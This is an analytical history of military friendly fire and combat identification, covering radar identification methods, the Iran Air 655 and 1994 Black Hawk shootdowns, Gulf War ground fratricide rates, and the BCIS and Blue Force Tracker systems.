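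The estimate is hard to check. The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) lists 515 Arab aircraft losses by cause: 334 in air combat, 100 to Israeli ground weapons, 22 destroyed on the ground and 59 unknown. It has no category for friendly fire. Werrell's lowest figure would account for three-quarters of the unknown losses, and his highest would exceed them. Either some of the aircraft lost to friendly fire are listed under another cause, perhaps as kills that Israeli pilots claimed, or the estimate is too high. The CIA warned that its information on the war was flawed and incomplete.

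Weapons and Warfare gives the same range of 45 to 60, but for Egyptian aircraft alone. This contradicts Werrell's figure, which covers all the Arab forces and includes the 20 Iraqi MiGs. Arab fire probably destroyed several dozen Arab aircraft, but nobody has published a definitive count.

Egypt's commanders considered their air force no match for Israel's, so they left the front mostly to missiles and guns and kept their fighter patrols further back. The air force still flew about 6,800 sorties, according to Weapons and Warfare, and the CIA estimated that Israel flew about 8,400 against Egypt. If both figures are roughly right, nearly half of the sorties on that front were Egyptian. Many stayed well away from the missile belt, but a gunner who assumed that every aircraft was Israeli would still have run a large risk of firing on an Egyptian one. The loss figures do not show how often a transponder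 failed, a crew had the wrong code or a gunner fired without checking.

Israel made similar mistakes on a smaller scale. Its gunners apparently shot down two Israeli aircraft, probably Mirages. They had probably recognised the type correctly but took the aircraft for the Mirages Egypt had received from Libya. In a survey of 843 Israeli tank commanders and crewmen, 118 reported that friendly aircraft had attacked them, though some may have misidentified the attackers.

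### Recognising an engine or a shape

Radar can recognise some aircraft types without help from the target. Early radar operators noticed that propellers made an echo flutter in a characteristic way. Jet engines produce a similar effect, called jet engine modulation. Radar waves enter the air intake, strike the rotating blades and come back with small changes in frequency, because some parts of the blades are moving towards the radar and others away from it.

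Because the blades pass at a steady rate, the changes repeat and produce evenly spaced frequencies on either side of the main echo. The spacing equals the number of blades multiplied by the revolutions per second. A fan with 30 blades turning 150 times a second would produce frequencies 4,500 hertz apart. A second row of 42 blades on the same shaft would produce its own set, 6,300 hertz apart. Both spacings change when the pilot moves the throttle, but the ratio between them stays at 1.4, which helps to identify the engine.

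Even a perfect reading identifies only the engine. Some American F-16s had General Electric engines, while others had a version of the Pratt & Whitney engine used in the F-15. Fighter and transport engines differ enough to tell apart, but the Boeing 757 airliner and the military C-17 transport use the same engine. The radar also needs a suitable view of the blades and may lose it when the target turns.

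Another method measures the aircraft's shape. An ordinary radar pulse lasts about a microsecond and can separate two objects only if one is at least 150 metres further away than the other, so a whole aircraft appears as a single blob. The smallest separation a radar can resolve is:

separation = speed of light × pulse length ÷ 2

A radar pulse lasting 5 billionths of a second can distinguish points 75 centimetres apart in range. An aircraft 15 metres long would then fill about 20 slices, each with its own echo strength. This pattern is called a range profile, and a computer can compare it with a catalogue of known types. But the same aircraft has a very different profile from the front and from the side, so the catalogue must cover every potentially hostile type from every angle. The developers also have to keep secret the features they rely on, even from some allies.

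Neither method shows which side an aircraft belongs to. Suppose the enemy is flying 30 aircraft of one type and an ally is flying 10. Even if a radar always recognised the type, there would be a 25% chance that any one of them was friendly. Better radar cannot reduce that figure, because the echo does not show who is flying the aircraft. The coalition faced this problem in 1991 with the French-made aircraft that both France and Iraq flew.

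Forces can also listen for a target's radio and radar transmissions, which vary between types of equipment. A pilot can avoid detection by staying silent, although an opponent might provoke a transmission by pretending to attack. This method usually identifies equipment too. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* reports that the US services agreed they would have to combine several measurements to identify an enemy.

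### Two kinds of evidence in the Gulf

The air rules for the 1991 Gulf War followed this principle. By the usual account, American fighter pilots needed more than one kind of evidence before firing at an aircraft they could not see. A missing IFF reply was not enough without positive evidence of an enemy, such as an engine signature or word from an airborne radar crew who had followed the target from an Iraqi airfield. The exact combinations the rules allowed are less certain. The Air Force also wanted positive evidence before Patriot batteries fired at aircraft, but the batteries had to get it from networks that could become overloaded in a large battle.

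Strict rules can let enemies escape. *Avoiding Fratricide* records an allegation that such rules let an Iraqi fighter get away early in the air war, and that the fighter later shot down a US Navy jet. In 1992 the Defense Department believed, without being sure, that a surface-to-air missile had destroyed the jet. A 2001 US intelligence assessment attributed the loss to an Iraqi MiG-25. That makes the allegation more plausible, but it doesn't establish that looser rules would have saved the pilot.

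Requiring a second kind of evidence before firing can spare most of the friends that a single check would wrongly flag. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile, and that a check correctly flags 90% of enemies and wrongly flags 5% of friends. It flags 9 enemies and about 50 friends, so the chance that a flagged aircraft is hostile is only 15%. Now suppose a second check has the same error rates, and the defenders fire only if both checks flag the target. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one check makes a mistake by the other no more likely, both checks flag 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of enemies but only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of friends. That is about 8 enemies and between 2 and 3 friends, which raises the chance that the target is hostile to 77%. However, about two enemies escape instead of one.

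This gain depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. Suppose that some fault affects a share *s* of friendly aircraft and makes both checks fail together. Each check still flags 5% of friends overall, and *r* is the rate at which it wrongly flags friends without the fault. The share of friends that both checks flag is then:

P(both flag | friend) = s + (1 − s) × r²

| Share of friends with the common fault | Friends that both checks flag | Chance that a target flagged twice is hostile |
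|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 3 | 77% |
| 0.5% | 7 | 54% |
| 1% | 12 | 41% |
| 2% | 21 | 28% |
| 5% | 50 | 14% |

*Each check alone gives 15%. The checks' results for enemies remain independent.*

A fault in one friendly aircraft in 100 removes more than half of the improvement. If the same fault causes every false alarm, the second check protects no friends and lets one more enemy escape. Testing each check separately would not reveal this, because each has a 5% error rate in every row.

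In combat, a single fault could easily affect several identification checks at once. In 1967 an Israeli Hawk missile apparently shot down a damaged Israeli A-4 that had entered a restricted area around a nuclear site, according to Werrell. Battle damage can both knock out a transponder and push an aircraft off its route, so silence and a suspicious position may have the same cause. A pilot who missed a briefing may have both the wrong code and the wrong corridor. An allied Mirage without a working Mode 4 set would fail to reply and also match a type flown by Iraq. If a controller's radio call and the symbol on a pilot's display both come from the same mistaken radar track, they repeat the same error.

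## Iran Air 655 and the Black Hawk shootdown: correct data, wrong identification

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines long-range radar, computerised tracking and missile control, followed the airliner accurately from take-off. Its tapes show that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code, but the crew reported a descending F-14 fighter to their captain.

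On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. A radar aircraft responsible for directing both the fighters and the helicopters had been receiving the helicopters' identification replies for several minutes. As with Iran Air 655, somebody on the attackers' side had information that could have stopped the attack.

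### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team used the ship's data tapes, which recorded the aircraft's movements second by second and many of the buttons operators pressed. The team had to rely on people's memories for most of what they had said inside the ship.

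The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the 4 July holiday. After a mistaken attack on the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987, commanders had told captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. At 10.13 a.m. Iranian time, *Vincennes* and another American ship opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, and flew towards the fighting.

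| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.17 | 47 | Civilian Mode 3 code 6760 | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10.18 | 44 | 2,500 feet, 232 knots | The identification supervisor has checked the airline timetable |
| 10.20 | 34 | 6,160 feet, 334 knots | The supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
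| 10.21 | 29 | 7,000 feet, about 350 knots | The captain plans to fire at 20 miles; an officer suggests an airliner |
| 10.22 | 20 | 10,000 feet, 360 knots | The captain waits; the ship radios a warning to an "Iranian F-14" |
| 10.23 | 16 | 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Late in this minute, reports of falling altitude begin |
| 10.24 | 12 to 10 | 12,370 to 12,950 feet, about 380 knots | The captain gives the order and two missiles leave the ship |

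The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship. Speed did little to identify it, because an Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400. Altitude was more useful, since the aircraft had climbed continuously. It had also stayed inside its 20-mile-wide airway, though about three miles from the centre line, which Captain William Rogers, the commander of *Vincennes*, thought unusual for an airliner.

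Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of his two main guns jammed. The ship then turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, throwing books and loose equipment around the control room. The large screens in front of him showed each track's position, course, speed and label, but not its current altitude. An assistant had labelled the aircraft's track "F-14". Altitude appeared only on small text displays at individual consoles, and Rogers left those to operators who, he said, had more training in reading them.

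### A military code from the wrong place

The F-14 label came from a reply with the code 1100 in Mode 2, a military mode. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code. The airliner could not have sent it, because Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode 2 equipment. The main Aegis computers never attached a Mode 2 code to the airliner's track.

The identification supervisor had seen the code on a separate device that displayed replies from a listening zone at whatever distance he chose, without linking them to a track. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen followed the aircraft towards the ship, but the listening zone stayed over the airfield because an operator had to move it by hand. A reply from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas would have appeared while he was looking at the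 airliner's track.

A parked aircraft at that distance would normally be below the radio horizon, but that morning layers of air near the sea were trapping radio waves and carrying them farther than usual, an effect called ducting. Fogarty thought the reply could have come from a transport or fighter on the ground, but nobody identified the aircraft. He also pointed to another aircraft that sent the Mode 1 code 11, which someone might confuse with 1100. It took off from Bandar Abbas at about the time of the missile launch, too late to have caused the first report, though it may have affected what operators later remembered seeing.

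The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed air reports to the command group, testified that he queried the aircraft again after the Mode 2 report and received only a Mode 3 reply, but the F-14 label stayed on the screen.

### Three accounts of the descent

As the aircraft climbed, the ship's own radio warnings gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, even though some of them addressed it as a fighter. According to Fogarty, Rogers also received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator began to report that it was descending, and eventually he was shouting. Rogers ordered the launch 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

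Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have confused distance with altitude. The coordinator was calling out figures about once a mile, and the distance was falling. He might have read the wrong figure, or listeners might have taken the distance for altitude if he gave only the distance.

A different explanation is that the airliner's track number had changed. *Vincennes* first reported the airliner to other ships over a data network as track 4474, while the nearby frigate USS *Sides* was tracking it as 4131. The computers matched the two tracks and kept 4131. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers then asked for an update on 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. The computers had by then given that number to a US Navy jet far away over the Gulf of Oman, so Rogers, who was asking about the airliner, got a correct report about the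 jet.

The tapes partly support this account. During the minute from 10.22, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, though the airliner never exceeded about 385. But the tapes also show 4474 disappearing from the system 40 seconds later, so it must have gone by about 10.23 and 45 seconds, roughly when the coordinator's reports of a descent began. Other crew members remembered hearing about a descent earlier, when the aircraft was 20 to 25 miles away, which would fit the track-number explanation better.

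Fogarty ruled out a track "crossover" because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 at the same time. Somebody could still have asked about an old number. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the tapes did not preserve what Rogers and his closest advisers called up on their own displays.

The third account is psychological. Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for advice, and they suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced they know what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. The coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14. He also considered the officer at the ship's air-defence console weak and inexperienced, and he used every gap on the circuit to remind the command group about the aircraft.

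The two advisers arrived after the hearings had closed and had to work with the crew's unreliable memories. Several of the crew remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at or before the missile hit. The airliner fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the impact, so some of the crew's memories of a diving fighter were probably of the airliner falling after it was hit.

The crew expected an attack, so they had little reason to question the wrong altitude reports. That expectation explains less well how the reports began. Rogers's main air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on a display directly in front of him but did not look at it. He testified that he had trusted reliable colleagues and had "no reason to doubt them".

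Senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, Fogarty's superior, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. He also argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data.

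Crowe reasoned that an attacker might send a civilian code or fly in an airway as a disguise. Both are possible, but an airliner does the same things, so by this reasoning its pilot could hardly show that he was harmless except by answering the radio or turning away. The pilot of Flight 655 was busy with the climb and with air traffic control, and was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency that the ship used. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, the ship's crew never tried the air traffic control frequencies.

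Recent experience may also have misled crews about how likely an aircraft was to be military. In the month before the Iran Air 655 shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But ships challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so these figures left out most of the more than one thousand airline flights that crossed the Gulf every week.

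The public also heard the crew's version first. Crowe initially described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### The captain who saw an airliner

Commander David Carlson of USS *Sides*, about 18 miles from *Vincennes*, was watching the same track. He judged it harmless because of its course relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions and previous experience of such flights. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, he recalls that the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft. Two of his crew identified it as an airliner and said they had told an officer, but the officer did not remember hearing it.

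Carlson did not pass his assessment to *Vincennes*. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he assumed that a ship with Aegis had a better picture than he did. *Vincennes* did have better data, but Carlson had no way of knowing that its crew were misreading them. The admiral who approved Rogers's plan to fire made a similar assumption. He could not check the track from his own ship, and Fogarty listed confidence in Rogers and in Aegis among the admiral's reasons for approving the plan. The admiral did tell Rogers to warn the aircraft first.

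The comparison between the captains is not entirely fair to Rogers. *Sides* was outside the gun battle, and the aircraft was not flying straight at it. Still, the two captains drew opposite conclusions from some of the same evidence. The lack of radar emissions suggested an airliner to Carlson, but Rogers knew that an F-14 could approach with its radar off.

Crowe stressed that no one had ever claimed that Aegis could identify an aircraft's type, and that people still had to make that judgement. To make it easier, Fogarty recommended that the large screens be able to show altitude and that the zone for IFF queries follow the selected track automatically. He also wanted ships to include an aircraft's transponder code in their warnings, so that the pilot would know the ship was calling him.

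### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq

The F-15 pilots in 1994 had more time than Rogers did, the weather was clear, and nobody was shooting at them. After the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. Controllers aboard an AWACS, an aircraft with a long-range radar, directed coalition flights. Fighters had orders to search the zone each day before other coalition aircraft entered. Army helicopters were exempt for their frequent trips to a base near the border, but nobody had told the fighter pilots.

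The two Black Hawks entered the zone about an hour before the F-15s. Coalition aircraft used Mode 1 code 42 outside the zone and 52 inside it, but the helicopter crews stayed on 42. Other Black Hawk pilots said they did the same and that nobody had told them it was wrong. When the lead F-15 pilot detected a slow, low-flying aircraft and queried it for code 52, he got no valid reply.

He then tried Mode 4, the encrypted military mode. The friendly symbol appeared for about a second, followed by four or five seconds with no reply. On the day of the shootdown he described the first result as positive. Nine days later he told investigators that it had been brief and blamed a fault in the equipment.

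The president of the Air Force's accident board blamed the missing Mode 1 reply on the helicopters' wrong code. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) rejected that explanation. The F-15 pilot's equipment should have shown any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever the code, on at least one of the settings he said he had used. The AWACS was receiving both kinds of reply from the helicopters at the time.

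Nobody has explained the Mode 4 result. Tests found that the lead pilot's equipment worked, although his wingman's set could not display Mode 4 test signals. The attack destroyed one helicopter's transponder and left the other too damaged for investigators to tell whether it had worked fully. The pilot gave more weight to the silence than to the brief reply, which was probably a mistake, because even a short encrypted reply is stronger evidence than silence.

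### Why the AWACS crew gave no warning

The lead pilot reported his contact to the AWACS twice. The first time, a controller said he had no radar contact there. The second time, a controller confirmed a radar return but did not mention that it might be friendly, even though the AWACS crew had spoken to the helicopters that morning.

In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey traced how the controllers lost awareness of the helicopters. The helicopters were flying among mountains, so their signals faded. The computer kept moving their track at its last known speed and direction, but without the letter H that marked a helicopter. When an H remained on the screen with no track, the surveillance officer sent an arrow to the senior director's display to ask about it. The director did not respond, and the arrow vanished after 60 seconds.

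At his court martial, the senior director said the crew had dropped the symbol because they assumed the helicopters had landed and did not want to show a position that might be wrong to commanders on the ground, who were watching the same picture. The crew could have marked the position as uncertain. Removing the symbol also removed the reminder that friendly helicopters were in the zone.

The helicopters' replies resumed about seven minutes before the shootdown and were continuous for two minutes. In the final two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the controllers to tell them apart. The controllers therefore had about five minutes to connect the replies with the pilots' reports. It was the crew's first day working together. Two experienced people had come along to help, but one was on a break and the other was resting.

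### The visual check

The rules required the pilots to look at the aircraft before firing. Each made one fast pass. The lead pilot said he looked for three or four seconds, and the wingman said he looked for two or three from further away. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on small wings, which made them resemble the Soviet-built Hind helicopters that Iraq flew. None of the pilots' training pictures showed Black Hawks with those tanks, and the Army had taken its photographs from the ground.

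The lead pilot checked a book of silhouettes, decided that the helicopters were Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "Tally two". The leader took this as agreement, but the wingman later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. An officer who examined the charges against the wingman thought the leader had probably announced the attack before hearing the reply. After one more failed Mode 1 query, the leader shot down one helicopter and the wingman shot down the other.

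Even if the two helicopters had been Hinds, that would not have shown that they were Iraqi. The lead pilot acknowledged to GAO that they could have been Syrian or Iranian, and US allies in the region flew Hinds too.

Orders also required pilots to report any unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS who had the authority to stop an attack. The pilots did not contact him. He was listening to them but did not step in, because he did not expect them to fire so quickly.

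### Error, expectation and drift

An Air Force task force attributed the shootdown to individual failures by the AWACS crew, who did not give the pilots an accurate picture, and by the pilots, who misidentified the helicopters. Much evidence supports this. The pilots had time for a second pass, since the official directing that day's flights reckoned that they could have flown back to Turkey, refuelled and returned before the helicopters could leave the zone. A week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off an interception. The operation's commander also suspected that the pilots had hurried because rival F-16s would arrive 10 to 15 minutes later, though this is only his opinion and not evidence of what they were thinking.

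Better discipline would have helped in both cases, but it is hard to blame the Black Hawk shootdown mainly on two careless pilots and a distracted crew. An Air Force official counted more than 130 separate mistakes in it. A court martial acquitted the senior director, the only officer to stand trial. If individual error is the main explanation for such cases, a human check after a machine cue is basically sound and people need to perform it properly.

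In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, an Army officer and himself a victim of friendly fire, looked for causes among individuals, groups and organisations, and found no single culprit. At the individual level, he argued that expectation had shaped what the pilots saw and heard. They had heard repeatedly that no friendly helicopters would be in the zone, and their IFF checks appeared to support this. A helicopter they could not see clearly then looked like a Hind, and an ambiguous "Tally two" sounded like confirmation.

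A visual check is useful only if it can contradict the machine. In an invented example, a target is equally likely to be a Hind or a Black Hawk. A pilot with no expectation, making a brief pass, correctly identifies 90% of Hinds and mistakes 20% of Black Hawks for Hinds. When he reports a Hind, he is right 82% of the time. If a failed IFF query makes him expect an enemy, and he now mistakes 70% of Black Hawks for Hinds while still identifying 90% of Hinds, that figure falls to 56%. He may feel just as certain, and to his commander the report sounds like independent confirmation of the machine's result.

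A person checking a machine should therefore, where possible, judge the raw evidence before learning the machine's answer, or look for evidence that the answer is wrong. The adviser on *Vincennes* could have done this by reading one number. It is less certain how strongly expectation affected the F-15 pilots, because they gave their accounts while facing possible criminal charges, and the leader had forgotten to switch on his cockpit recorder.

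Snook's idea of "practical drift" helps explain why the pilots had wrong information to begin with. He used the term for the way local habits gradually move away from written procedures while appearing to work. AWACS crews normally left helicopters with the controller for flights heading to the zone, because helicopters usually stayed near its edge and passing them to another controller seemed a waste of effort. On 14 April the helicopters flew deep into the zone, and the zone's own controller did not know they were there.

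Leveson and colleagues agree about the drift but dispute part of Snook's account. He blamed a broken computer terminal for separating the two controllers and disrupting their communication. They reply that the controllers did not normally hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side, so a working terminal might have made no difference.

Their own analysis examines which safety rule somebody should have enforced at each level of command, and why they failed to. Pilots, for instance, needed to know which friendly aircraft were in the zone. F-16 pilots had the helicopter schedules because their squadron's leader had gone out of his way to get them. The operation's commander flew with that squadron and assumed that everyone received the same information, but the F-15 pilots did not. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter crews had complained that fighters kept locking their radars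 onto them and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters by radio, but they got compatible radios only after the shootdown.

The organisational explanation suggests that a human check may be formally in place without anyone actually checking. The F-15 pilots relied on the AWACS crew to know about friendly aircraft. The officer with authority to stop the pilots expected them to ask first, and the lead pilot relied on a wingman who had not identified the target. Similarly, in 1988, Carlson and the admiral both trusted the ship with the best radar. Adding another person achieves little unless that person has separate information, a clear duty to speak and enough time to be heard.

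Within days of the 1994 shootdown, commanders began to give pilots more information before they met an unknown aircraft. They added helicopter flight times to the daily orders and required every aircraft to pass a Mode 4 check, confirmed by voice, before entering the zone. They also had white stripes painted on the Black Hawks' rotor blades, a version of the markings Allied aircraft wore over Normandy.

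## Friendly fire on the ground and the tracking of friendly units, 1991 to 2014

Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24%. The figure shocked a military that had long assumed friendly fire caused about 2% of casualties. All 35 belonged to ground forces. According to Deseret News' *Friendly fire killed 35 of 148 Americans in Gulf*, other ground units killed 24 of them and aircraft killed 11.

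By 1991 aircraft had carried identification transponders for half a century, but American tanks had none. The tanks also lacked compasses, because a magnetic compass is useless inside a 60-ton steel vehicle. Over the next two decades the Army tried a device that let a gunner query another vehicle, and then a shared map of friendly positions.

### How common friendly fire is

The Pentagon first counted six friendly fire incidents and 11 deaths in the Gulf War. Investigators then tested for chemical traces of American munitions and raised the count to 28 incidents and 35 deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Friendly Fire’ Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans*. American tanks fired depleted uranium shells, which Iraqi tanks did not have, so uranium on a wrecked American vehicle showed that an American tank had hit it. Better detection alone raised the share of the 148 American combat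 deaths attributed to friendly fire from about 7% to 24%.

The 2% figure came from studies without such tests. Shrader (1982), in *Amicicide*, collected 269 instances from earlier wars and concluded that friendly fire caused somewhat less than 2% of casualties. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), the full congressional study of friendly fire, argued that this was far too low because most cases never entered the records. Casualty forms had no category for friendly fire, and clerks in Vietnam filed such deaths under headings such as "misadventure". An officer could end his career by reporting a mistake, and mistakes often went unnoticed. After a night battle off Guadalcanal in 1942, the crew of the American cruiser *Atlanta* found 19 hits from shells containing green dye. American ships used different dyes to tell their splashes apart, and another American cruiser,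 the *San Francisco*, used green.

A few doctors and Army researchers had avoided this problem by examining every casualty in a particular group. In one American battalion that fought in New Georgia and Burma in the Second World War, friendly fire caused 13% of deaths. In autopsies of 91 soldiers killed on Bougainville, in the Pacific, the share was 24%. In Vietnam, researchers counted wounds from four types of weapon that almost certainly belonged to American or allied troops, and those wounds alone accounted for 11% of American casualties.

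The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that 15 to 20% might be normal. The surveys are good evidence against the 2% figure, but they don't establish a more accurate one. They covered few units, and the Pacific and Burma surveys covered jungle fighting. The Vietnam figure could be too high if the enemy had captured some of the weapons it counted, or too low because it left out all other American weapons.

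Friendly fire's share of deaths also depends on how many soldiers the enemy kills. Iraqi forces killed few Americans in 1991, so each friendly-fire death raised the share more. Some analysts preferred to compare the 35 friendly-fire deaths with the 20,000 or more Iraqis killed, which gives a rate well under 1%. That comparison makes more sense in a close war, where relative losses help decide who wins. There was little doubt about the winner in 1991, so the number of American deaths was a better measure of the problem.

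### Lost neighbours and hot wheels

The tanks' thermal sights could show a warm vehicle at night, but often not clearly enough to identify it. Major Bill McKean, an Army cavalry officer, explained in *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (Garamone, 1999) that American weapons could kill a target from farther away than their crews could identify it.

Crews relied on what they believed about the positions of other units, and they were often wrong. On one night in the Gulf War, two American units were driving in parallel, separated by a low rise. Iraqi infantry fired rocket-propelled grenades at one unit's infantry vehicles. Tank crews in the other unit saw the explosions, mistook them for the gun flashes of Iraqi tanks, and fired, hitting some of the American vehicles. GAO investigated another friendly-fire incident, involving engineers from an armoured division, that occurred after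 part of an armoured cavalry regiment crossed the boundary between two Army corps at about 2.30 a.m.

A third case shows the danger of trusting position reports completely. A group of tank crews had confirmed by radio that all of a neighbouring unit was behind them. They destroyed two Iraqi tanks that crossed in front of them, and minutes later saw two more armoured vehicles going the same way. These were the neighbouring unit's scouts. One gunner noticed that the wheels glowed in his thermal sight, as they did on American infantry vehicles, and called on the others to hold fire.

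Training exercises gave a rough idea of which information would help most. At the National Training Center in California, units fought mock battles with lasers while computers recorded the vehicles' positions and who hit whom. A small study by the research organisation RAND looked at 83 battalion-sized battles and analysed 18 cases of friendly fire. In half of them, the shooter would have held fire if he had known where a neighbouring unit was. In another third, he needed the position of a single stray vehicle. In the remaining sixth, the victim was so close to the enemy that an identification device was the only sure remedy. The study suggested that knowing where friendly forces were might prevent more deaths than identification devices would. But the sample was small and came from one desert, and units at a test range in Germany appeared to have more trouble with misidentification than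 with getting lost.

### A transponder for tanks

During the Gulf War, crews marked vehicles with tape that showed up in thermal sights. The Army also used small flashing infrared lights that were visible through night-vision goggles. The lights were cheap, but an enemy with goggles could see them too, and they did not show up in the thermal sights that American tank gunners used to aim.

After the war the Army tested several devices in the Texas desert and chose the design that became the Battlefield Combat Identification System (BCIS). According to the Federation of American Scientists, its antenna pointed wherever the gunner's sight pointed and sent an encrypted query at 38 gigahertz. A friendly vehicle with the right equipment sent back an encrypted reply.

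The high frequency allowed a narrow beam, so a query would not set off every transponder nearby. The beam also passed through dust and smoke that could stop a laser. Because the query was encrypted, an enemy could not find hidden tanks by sweeping a beam along a line of trees and detecting their replies. The exchange had to be quick, because crews trained to fire within ten seconds of detecting a target, and good crews did so in six.

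Like an aircraft IFF system, BCIS could recognise only friends with matching equipment. If half of an army's vehicles had it, and the sets were spread at random, only a quarter of encounters between two friendly vehicles would involve a shooter able to ask and a target able to answer:

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

An army could instead give all its sets to a few brigades. But the Office of Technology Assessment found that friendly fire between neighbouring units became more likely the further apart they were in the chain of command. The most dangerous encounters would then be between a brigade with BCIS and a brigade or ally without it. The equipment was also hard to fit to fast jets, so it offered little protection against attacks from the air.

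Cost made wide coverage unlikely. The Army first set aside up to $100 million to fit BCIS sets to about 1,500 vehicles, or roughly $66,000 each. GAO warned that 1,500 was too few for a large operation, and that the Army might have to scrap the sets if they didn't fit its long-term system. By 2001 GAO expected the Army's query systems to cost more than $1 billion to develop, field and maintain. The Pentagon's inspector general recommended stopping production until the Army could show that BCIS was affordable, according to Inside Defense, a trade news service. The Army later cancelled the programme, and cost is the best-documented reason.

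One later design, from the European company Cassidian, let a warplane use its existing Mode 5 equipment to query a small transponder on a ground vehicle. It worked in tests, but the military news site StrategyPage (2013) reported that no electronic device to protect ground troops from friendly fire had yet entered service after more than a decade of serious attempts.

### Blue Force Tracker and the age of a position

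The Army had more success with blue-force tracking, which displays the reported positions of friendly units on a shared digital map. In its main system, Blue Force Tracker, a GPS receiver works out a vehicle's position and a radio sends it by satellite to a network operations centre. The centre combines it with reports from other vehicles and broadcasts the result back by satellite. Each vehicle's computer then shows the others as icons on a map. Users can also add icons for enemy troops, minefields and roadside bombs.

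The Army rushed the system into service for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and distributed another 50,000 trackers over the next few years. Commanders could see where their units were without radioing each one, so the system was useful even when nobody was about to shoot. But StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2012) reports that updates often arrived up to five minutes late.

The possible error is simply speed multiplied by delay. A vehicle driving at 40 kilometres per hour covers 3.3 kilometres in five minutes:

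40 km/h × (5 ÷ 60) h ≈ 3.3 km

| | 10 seconds old | 1 minute old | 5 minutes old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol on foot, 4 km/h | 11 m | 67 m | 330 m |
| Vehicle, 40 km/h | 110 m | 670 m | 3.3 km |
| Helicopter, 200 km/h | 560 m | 3.3 km | 17 km |

*Greatest distance between a unit and its icon, if the reported position was exact.*

If the vehicle could have gone in any direction, it might be anywhere in a circle of about 35 square kilometres. That precision is enough for a commander who wants to know which valley a company is in, but not for a gunner identifying what is in his sights. A user's own position comes straight from his GPS receiver, so his icon can be current while the others around it are minutes old.

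The delay was worst for aircraft. In Defense One's *Blue Force Tracking system's next gen comes closer to real time* (2008), Al Abejon, who managed the aviation version, said that the picture had been good enough for five years but did not meet the Army's stated requirement. The next version sent data through a ground station instead of all the way to the operations centre. This cut update times from minutes to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army to upgrade force-tracking system*. *Army fields next-generation blue force tracking system* (Schwerin, 2011) reports that five brigades had a faster, encrypted version by July 2011.

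A faster network did not correct errors in the icons that people placed by hand. Soldiers in Iraq kept finding that roadside bombs marked on the map were not there, and they began to lose faith in the system. This distrust is the opposite of automation bias, but it can be just as dangerous, because a soldier who ignores false warnings may also ignore a correct one.

### What an empty place on the map means

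A tank's computer could in principle use the map to check a target. The computer has the tank's own position, a laser measures the distance to the target, and the direction of the gun gives the bearing. From these it could calculate the target's position and compare it with the reported positions of friendly units.

If a friendly unit has reported that position, the gunner has good reason to wait, but he still doesn't know that the vehicle in his sight is the friendly one. At a range of two kilometres, an error of one degree in the bearing moves the calculated position by 35 metres. The friendly vehicle could be behind a group of trees, with an enemy vehicle in front of them.

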